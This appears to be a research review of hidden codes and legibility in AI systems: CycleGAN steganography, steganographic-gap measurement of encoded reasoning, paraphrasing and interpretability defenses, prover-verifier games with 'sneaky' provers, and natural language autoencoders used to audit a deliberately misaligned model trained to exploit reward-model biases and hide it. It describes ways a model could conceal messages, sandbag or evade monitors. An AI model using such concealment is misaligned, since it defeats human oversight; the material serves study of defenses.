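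A simple code could do this. Suppose the grey has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. F could write 201 wherever the roof has a dot and 199 everywhere else. A person would see plain grey, while G could read the dots from the difference.

To look for such a signal, Chu and colleagues increased the contrast within each small area of the map. Fine patterns appeared in areas that had looked empty, and a real map treated in the same way did not have this extra signal. They then added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

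V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

V was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variation rather than in the streets and blocks a person would read.

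The code had some structure. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a field in the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. But each change extended far beyond the tree's position, and adding it to a different map did not reliably produce a tree. A person could not easily list what each pattern means, because the meaning depends on the rest of the map.

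The signal was also easy to forge. Chu and colleagues picked a map of one place and a photograph of another, then gradually adjusted the map's pixels to bring G's output closer to the photograph. A change too small to see could make G produce the chosen photograph from virtually any map. They argue that training does much the same thing, because the cycle loss rewards F for finding small changes that steer G. G also learns to respond to these changes, and the change needed for a forgery shrank as training went on. The forgeries show that a signal can be optimized to control a decoder even when the decoder is fixed, although G had already learned to respond to faint signals.

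### Closing the channel

Chu and colleagues suggested that networks unable to hide information might learn more meaningful translations. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found that two other translation methods also hid information, and tested two ways to prevent it. In one example, CycleGAN had to turn scenes from a video game into maps that mark each type of object with a colour. It marked a car as part building and part tree, but the second network still reconstructed the car perfectly, so the round-trip score did not reveal the error in the map.

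Their first remedy adds faint random noise to the translated image before the second network receives it, so a faint code no longer helps. The second remedy adds another network, which receives the original and the reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction. They tested both on a task that required replacing one computer-generated actor with another.

| Training | Error of the visible translation | Sensitivity to noise |
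|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With added noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With guessing network | 23.6 | 2.4 |

Both remedies improved the translation, as Chu and colleagues had hoped. The ordinary CycleGAN was sensitive to noise even though the two kinds of image in this task are equally detailed, so a pair of networks may use a hidden signal even when the visible image has room for the information.

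Bashkirova and colleagues judged other translations with an independent evaluator, a network trained separately on correctly matched pairs. They also replaced every pixel in a map with the nearest official colour, which erases faint variations, and checked what the second network could still reconstruct. The pair of networks trained with the guessing network relied more on the visible map than the ordinary pair, but it still tended to hide the road markings.

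*StegoGAN* (2024) combines noise with a separate route for details that the translated image cannot show. Chu and colleagues had proposed a similar fix, an extra image channel for the missing information. Such a channel reduces the pressure to hide information in the visible image, but it has no labels, so its contents may be as hard to read as the side channels in concept-based language models.

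### Measuring hidden content in text

Adding faint noise cannot disrupt a code hidden in text, because a word cannot change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A code in text must use word choice, format or content, as in the counterexamples from the eliciting latent knowledge contest. Several studies have found that language models can learn to encode their reasoning when training puts pressure on what they write.

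Anwar and colleagues tested whether their steganographic gap can measure such codes. In most of their experiments, a language model writes out its reasoning about a question and then acts as the receiver of its own text. The sentinel is a trusted model that does not know the code. Each model answers the question with and without the reasoning, and must answer immediately so that it cannot work out the problem itself. The gap compares how much the reasoning helps each model. Because current models are weak at hiding information, the researchers created the codes themselves.

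In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B solved school maths problems. The researchers enciphered a random share of the words in its reasoning with ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The receiver got the original text, and two sentinels got the enciphered version. One sentinel was the same model as the receiver, and the other was a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

| Share of words enciphered | 14B sentinel's accuracy | Normalised gap, 14B sentinel | Normalised gap, 3B sentinel |
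|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 25% | 86% | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 39% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 28% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap grew steadily with the share of words enciphered. The smaller sentinel had negative values because it solved only 15% of the problems unaided, compared with 32% for the receiver, and so had more to gain from plain reasoning. With a quarter of the words enciphered, its gap was still slightly negative, so a developer who used only this sentinel would have missed the code.

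ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so the researchers had first written out the numbers as words. When they skipped this step, the gap stayed below about 0.15 even with every word enciphered, because the sentinel could find the answer from the digits. They then inserted sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode" into about half of the texts and asked the sentinel to detect them. With every word enciphered and the digits unchanged, the normalised gap was 0.01 for finding the answer to the maths problem and 0.99 for detecting the inserted sentences.

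In the second experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models to track a series of coin flips. One model used the code words "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A third learned the task in plain language.

| Receiver's code words | Sentinel's code words | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
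| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |

In the last two rows, the sentinel lacks two of the receiver's code words, but the gaps differ widely. A sentinel that has "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps interpret enough of the text without the other two. The number of missing words would not have predicted this difference, so Anwar and colleagues recommend measuring what each sentinel can do.

A code that everyone can read produces no gap between the trained model and an untrained version. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, and then to decide each application from the summary. An untrained version of the model predicted the decision just as accurately, at 88%. Neither version could tell the applicant's nationality from the summary, although nationality had determined its tone, so an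 overseer could predict the decision without learning the reason for it.

### What paraphrasing removes

If a code depends on particular words, rewriting the text should remove it. Anwar and colleagues tested this with six codes for nationality in loan summaries. They fine-tuned a model to write the coded summaries and to decide applications from them. In their data, nationality determined every decision, while the applicant's finances predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. Another copy of the original model then paraphrased the summaries, either lightly or with instructions to disrupt every possible code.

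| What differs between the two nationalities | Accuracy on originals | After light paraphrase | After heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Lists with numbers or dashes | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
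| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two codes survived because they are part of the meaning, like a reporter's choice of world.

The heavy paraphrase also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones, making them twelve times too high. A fall in accuracy may therefore come from lost facts rather than the removal of a hidden code.

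This matters for a test Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. The test trains one copy of a base model on another model's original reasoning and a second copy on paraphrases of that reasoning. If the second copy performs worse, the original may have contained a useful code. Anwar and colleagues object that the second copy may also perform worse because paraphrasing removed facts, and that equal performance may mean the code survived paraphrasing. In their experiment, the steganographic gap was 27 to 52 percentage points across all six codes. After heavy paraphrasing, it was still 42 and 30 points for the two codes that hid information in the text's meaning.

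A paraphraser can do better if it is trained to reduce the gap. For the coin-flip model with four code words, the researchers rewarded a paraphraser for reducing the gap and penalised it when the receiver's answers got worse. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06, with the sentinel's gain from the text rising from about 4 to 48 points while the receiver's stayed at 51. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91. Training on the gap requires questions with known answers, and it would also reward a paraphraser for working out the answer and stating it.

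### The choice of sentinel

Anwar and colleagues describe dependence on the sentinel as a drawback of their method, and a poorly matched sentinel can inflate the gap. In the experiment with loan summaries, the code in the headings first appeared to give a gap of 52 points. Part of that gap arose because the coded summaries were longer and more hedged than those the sentinel had learned from. When the researchers had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduced the gap to about 35 points.

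Letting the sentinel reason longer can also help. On the coin-flip task, the gap shrank as the researchers let it write more before answering, and it more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads.

A more capable model is not always a better sentinel. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters while writing programs that misbehave on a secret input. The sentinels had to identify that input from the enciphered reasoning. After 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 when the sentinel was GPT-4.1 without this fine-tuning and 1.00 when it was GPT-5. But GPT-5 often returned an empty response to enciphered text, so it may have scored worse because it refused to try.

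The normalised gap can also hide a decline in the receiver's performance. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the value for GPT-5 rose from 0.65 to 1.00, which looks like a stronger code, but the receiver's success at finding the secret input fell from 87% to 24%, and the gap in percentage points fell from 56 to 24.

The test itself also has limits. The overseer has to choose a question that the hidden information helps to answer, which Anwar and colleagues call "a key shortcoming". They consider timing the main security weakness, because a receiver that acts on a hidden message only after the test may show no gap. A receiver could also deliberately do badly to hide its advantage. The test may also leave out something that the receiver will know later. Suppose a writer hides one bit that gives the correct answer on even dates and the opposite answer on odd dates. A receiver that does not know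 the date gains nothing from the bit, so the gap is zero, but it can work out the answer once it learns the date. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that for any finite set of test questions, some hidden message can escape detection. Adding questions still helps, because fewer messages escape all of them.

The readers in these experiments were all language models, so the results do not measure how much a person would have understood. The researchers also planted most of the codes, and a code that develops by itself may be less tidy and easier to disrupt.

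### A cipher that stayed readable inside the model

Overseers who cannot read a text may still be able to read the activations of the model that wrote it. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this with ROT-13, the same cipher that left the 14B sentinel with no gain when it covered every word. They collected responses to ordinary user prompts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which normally reasons in English. They converted the reasoning to ROT-13, left the final answers in English and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples. They trained the model only on the text and did not reward it for keeping its internal states readable.

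They then asked the model 50 multi-step questions, including one about the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer it, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. It gave the right capital 72% of the time, and its enciphered reasoning usually named the right person and state.

Fang and Marks read the activations with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation into a word the same way the model converts its last layer's. This shows what word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The method trains no new reader, so the model and a reader cannot develop a code together.

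In the middle and later layers, the most likely word was often the English translation of the enciphered word that the model was about to complete. The match was best around layer 58. For a question about the US president in 1905, the activations there gave "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born", which a person can follow without knowing the cipher.

Fang and Marks also automated the translation, without using the cipher or the original English model:

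1. Read the most likely word from the activation at each position, and drop repetitions.
2. Keep only the words that the model predicts with enough confidence.
3. Have a small language model turn the remaining words into a readable paragraph.

A larger language model graded how similar the paragraph was to the true English reasoning. Translations from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging several layers added little, but the confidence threshold improved the scores significantly.

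Simple probes gave similar evidence. The researchers recorded the model's activation after it read a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English, then subtracted its activations for random words. The result was most similar to the activations from the enciphered reasoning where that reasoning discussed her. The model therefore represented the person in much the same way whether her name was in English or in cipher.

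The likely reason is that fine-tuning changed the model only slightly. The model had already learned to reason in English, and it was trained on its own English reasoning with the letters replaced. The easiest solution may have been to keep the English representations and encipher the words in the last layers. Fang and Marks caution that a code developed through reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map onto English as easily. The activations behind it might then also be harder to read.

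## Solutions written so that a smaller model can check them

Training a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check can also make them easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. People working under a time limit judged these solutions more accurately than solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. Training changed the prover's weights, but the reward depended only on the written solution, and the researchers did not examine whether the prover's activations became easier to read.

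A solution is legible, in this sense, if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error. It doesn't have to describe how the prover found the answer. A prover could guess the answer from a pattern in the question and then write a valid derivation, and the solution would still be legible.

### One round of the game

The method adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. Ideally, it would end with a prover and a verifier that meet two conditions:

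- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions can hold. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of language models. The conditions also don't require that people can understand the solutions. If the prover's answers were right, a verifier that solved every problem itself and looked only at the final answer would meet both conditions, even if the prover's reasoning was gibberish.

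Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had a little supervised training on maths texts, including derivations written by people. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. The researchers split the training problems into two halves, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. One round goes as follows:

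1. Provers from earlier rounds write solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. The researchers mix these with solutions from the original prover, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong ones. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. A verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The researchers freeze the verifier. A prover also starts from its original weights, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution, and in the sneaky role a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
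4. The prover learns by reinforcement, with a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution suits the role.
5. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next round. Nothing else carries over.

The verifier trains on

loss = −ln σ(V(right solution) − V(wrong solution)) + λ × average of V²

where V is its score and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. The second term keeps the scores centred on zero.

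For the prover, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the solutions it wrote for the same problem in the same role. Then

reward = V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role

reward = −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role

reward = −1, if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, which average zero. If the first is right and the second is wrong, they earn 2 and −0.5. The other two earn −1 even if they are right. The reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct, and the researchers found that this made training work better. They also subtract a small KL penalty, which grows as the prover's text drifts from what the original prover would have written.

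The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round set the problem up correctly but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and so got 75 for the father's. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader could find the error only by going back to the question.

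### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and did not learn whether their judgements were right. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

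The solutions came from three kinds of prover. Before reinforcement learning, the prover made many mistakes, but people could reliably tell its right solutions from its wrong ones.

The second prover was rewarded only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People judged its solutions more slowly, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The judges' accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

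The third was the helpful prover from the game. People judged its solutions more quickly and accurately with each round, and by the end they did about as well as with the original prover's solutions. The game therefore made the prover more accurate, but its solutions ended up only about as clear as they had been before training. The time limit may have exaggerated the harm from training on correctness alone, because that training produced longer solutions, which people may not have finished reading.

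The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. In an earlier pilot study, people became worse at judging its solutions over the rounds, which would mean that errors chosen to fool a small model also fool people. But the study had only ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, whereas learning should have made the contractors better.

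### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but the larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, the attacks failed on every verifier after the first round.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. One prover, asked about Shawna's father, repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "some useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this small may not be able to check solutions, so the prover can raise its score with text that people can't understand.

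When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. A large verifier may also be able to solve school maths problems unaided, in which case its score would depend little on how clearly the prover writes. The human judgements for this verifier size came from the flawed pilot. The researchers also caution that better training settings might have helped at both extremes of verifier size.

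### The legibility tax and a separate translator

Training with the prover-verifier game raised accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone. The accuracy a developer gives up for legibility is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% and 80% for the two provers.

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the model has to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second could rewrite the solution for readers. This would also spare the first model's reasoning from training pressure that might teach the model to hide its intentions.

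Kim and Lee built such a system from small open models. They trained a solver based on Llama-2-7b to produce correct answers, then froze it. A translator based on the same model rewrote the solver's text, and a verifier based on Qwen2-1.5B scored the result. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it received the true answer and had to argue for a different one.

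| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could match the solver by copying. The ordinary game may also do better than the table suggests. Kim and Lee's version differed from the original in several ways, and they acknowledge that their prover might have been more accurate if it could have reasoned before writing its proof. They did not test either system's solutions on people, so the table does not show whether the translator made solutions more legible.

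Separating solving from translating also creates a problem of faithfulness. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, whatever the steps in between. In one example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation had become shorter. It listed 42 and 126 and then gave the answer as 168, leaving out the addition, so its steps no longer led to its answer. The sneaky translator listed the same two numbers and gave the answer as 126.

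The problem is worse when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, because a faithful translator must then present a wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version of the game, the faithful translator's reward rises if it fools the verifier, just as the sneaky translator's does. In practice, Kim and Lee reversed the reward for convincing translations of wrong answers. That discourages the translator from arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, but it works only in training, where the developer knows the right one. They do not report whether the trained translator writes less convincingly when the solver is wrong.

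### Harder problems

A person can check most school maths in under a minute. Several studies suggest that, on harder problems, a text can help models without helping people.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 undergraduates and three language models answers to 40 competition-level maths problems and asked whether each answer was correct. When the answers came with a written justification, the models' accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, while the students' accuracy fell from 84% to 81%.

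The contrast between the models and the students is smaller than it looks. The researchers had chosen problems on which models judging the answer alone would be right about half the time, which left the models a lot of room to improve. When the models could reason before judging, they scored 85% even without the justification. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the students' decline was only about four judgements out of 152. The students seem to have been able to check most answers themselves, and the justifications added little. Nobody had trained the writers to make their justifications easy to check.

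Zhu and colleagues also measured how training affects checkability, using only models as judges. Before Tulu3.1-8B was trained on preferred and rejected responses, the judges caught 72% of the wrong answers that they would have accepted without a justification. Afterwards, they caught 60%. Rewriting the justifications as numbered steps or in simpler language made the judges less accurate on school maths. Comparing each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed did help. A tidier layout may therefore make a solution look easier to check without giving the reader a new way to find errors.

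*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how well small models could finish a problem when given part of a larger model's reasoning. Among 12 larger models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped small models less, and the most accurate one ranked 11th for helpfulness. On maths, small models were also better at detecting errors in the reasoning of models that ranked higher. On graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. They think this is because checking science requires facts that the small models did not know. They did not test people, and they note that the results for people could differ.

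Two related studies asked people to rate how easy different kinds of reasoning were to understand. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also used each kind to train language models. Reasoning from the model R1 improved the trained models most, but people rated it the hardest to understand. They rated correct reasoning generated by an algorithm the easiest, and it improved the models least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the same pattern in people's ratings, with R1's reasoning also rated as requiring the most mental effort. The ratings don't show how well people could have caught errors, and the models were learning from the reasoning, not checking it.

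In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions that four AI systems had written to ten research-level mathematics problems. Some solutions were essentially publishable, but the referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest steps, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. The later sneaky solutions in the OpenAI experiment were similarly uneven. When GPT-4 graded them in small portions, the average portion became sounder over the rounds, while the worst portion remained clearly flawed. A reader who checks only part of such a solution will probably miss the flaw.

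None of these studies trained a writer against a small verifier and then tested people on harder problems, so the evidence that legibility carries over from small models to people still comes mainly from school maths.

### What might have prevented a private code

A private code between the prover and the verifier could be very simple, because it only has to convey whether the answer is right. Suppose the helpful prover happens to begin its last line with "Hence" and the sneaky prover with "Thus". Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier could score well by looking only at that word.

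The sneaky prover makes such a code hard to sustain because it can copy the helpful prover's word, as the competing selectors of Chang and colleagues can. "Hence" will then appear in both right and wrong solutions given to the next verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues found signs of this process. They trained a very small network to tell which role had produced a solution. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round, but little better than guessing in the last. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that did not suit its role. With this reward, the two roles kept distinct styles throughout, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool, possibly because it had learned to recognise the styles. They did not test those solutions on people.

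They also removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier. People's accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds. This fits the idea that the sneaky role matters for human legibility, but the result comes from the flawed pilot.

Two other safeguards, a warm start and a KL penalty, were not enough by themselves. The warm start was supervised training on human-readable examples before reinforcement learning, and the penalty kept the prover close to that starting point. The prover trained only for correctness had the same two safeguards, and its text still became unintelligible. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but the researchers did not vary it. The game had similar results when they left out the supervised maths training, but they report no human test of that version, and the model had presumably already learned ordinary language in pretraining.

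The verifier was also frozen while the prover learned, but each new verifier trained on earlier provers' solutions, so the two could still adapt to each other over several rounds. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, tested a reader that stays frozen throughout. A strong and a weak model wrote solutions to school maths problems together, and a coin toss decided which model wrote each word. Only the strong model learned, from the solutions that ended in the right answer. At first it used a special notation for calculations in 99% of its answers. The weak model did not use this notation, and the strong model stopped using it within 20 updates. When the strong model trained on solutions it had written alone, it kept the notation.

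When the weak model wrote in Bulgarian, the strong model switched from English to Bulgarian, so training with a frozen weak model helps only people who share that model's conventions. West and colleagues did not test people, and they warn that training both models could produce private codes unless something anchors the language.

Using several different readers might also help, because a code would have to work for all of them. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway and rewarded the model when three different listener models continued from that point and reached its answer. On one set of hard reasoning problems, the rate at which the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer rose from 56.7% to 59.3%. When the listeners were three copies of the model itself,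 the rate reached only 57.3%. The differences are small, and a language model, not people, judged whether the reasoning had become clearer.

Kirchner and colleagues did not separately test the effects of using fresh weights in each round and giving each player separate problems. Fresh weights should help, because a prover that starts again has to rediscover any convention. But the verifier still trains on solutions from earlier rounds, so a convention could survive in that data. The researchers also trained every verifier with known answers, an external target that developers lack for problems people cannot check.

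## Natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, one network, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both networks to bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. They left the target model frozen.

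### The training objective

Both networks start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally be. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train on

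loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns from the size of its errors, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, like the listener and the speaker in a signalling game. The loss does not reward readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start, a KL penalty and a length limit to keep the text readable.

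For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the list. This training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the activation contains.

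In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose, so the reconstructor could evidently use text that people could not read. This is consistent with a private code, but the researchers do not report whether any other network could read the text.

The KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its warm-started version. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the settings for a system they trained on the open model Qwen3-8B. In simplified form, their verbalizer's score is

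score = −‖h − ĥ‖² − 0.01 × drift from the warm-started verbalizer

They limit descriptions to 150 tokens, while the limit for the Claude models was just under 500. Without a limit, the verbalizer could copy out the whole text that produced the activation. Reconstruction would then be easy, but the reader would learn nothing new. The limit still leaves plenty of room for a code, because 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 8,300 bits.

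Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar method and expected the writer's initial behavior to matter a great deal. If the writer begins by describing activations, the reader learns to work from descriptions and the shared score reinforces them, but the score will reinforce guessing if the writer begins by guessing the original text.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry meaning

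Further training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The FVE could also rise if the descriptions became a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had separate language models answer questions from the descriptions. The answers to all five kinds of question improved as the FVE rose, though some gains were small. Accuracy at classifying texts from the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, for example, rose from 83% to 86%, so most of that accuracy was already present after the warm start.

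Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions can reveal information that the target model does not report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period and the essay writer's native language, wording each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. A reader that had not trained with the pair could therefore use the information in the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable reader could use.

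Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This makes a code in the wording or order of the points unlikely, but it does not rule out a code in the content, like the one that survived paraphrasing in Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries.

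The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the target model's behaviour would change. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then changed the model's activation at that position to

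h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

and α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" produced a line about a mouse, which would probably not have happened if "rabbit" had been an arbitrary symbol for something else. But the reconstructor began as a copy of the target model's own layers and already encodes the meaning of "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward"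 to "penalty" in the description of one activation increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the activation did, although the edit contained no request for an odd number. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### An audit for a hidden objective

The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

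An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with only other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models.

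The agent had not trained with the verbalizer, so it must have got this information from the ordinary meaning of the text. It is less clear that the verbalizer got it from the activation. The autoencoder's training text did not include the invented documents, but its two networks started as copies of the misaligned model, which had read them, so the verbalizer may have recalled the study from its own weights. Its explanation would still help an auditor find the motive, but would not show what the model was computing at that moment.

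Another case has better outside confirmation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began to use it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

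Anthropic also uses the descriptions to estimate how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The descriptions suggested this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic versions of the tests tended to lower the figure. Nobody can observe whether the model recognised the tests, so the figures are more useful for comparing situations than as absolute rates.

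### False details that help reconstruction

Descriptions often make plainly false claims about the text. One description of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a real collection of such records that the text did not mention.

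Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this follows from the objective, because a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, the descriptions from Chalnev's system were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet when a text had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. The description still conveyed that a female character was giving away counted objects, which may have been enough for the reader to find a similar activation.

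False details can help the reconstructor, and more training does not necessarily remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, so training should favour true claims. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and writing quality declined.
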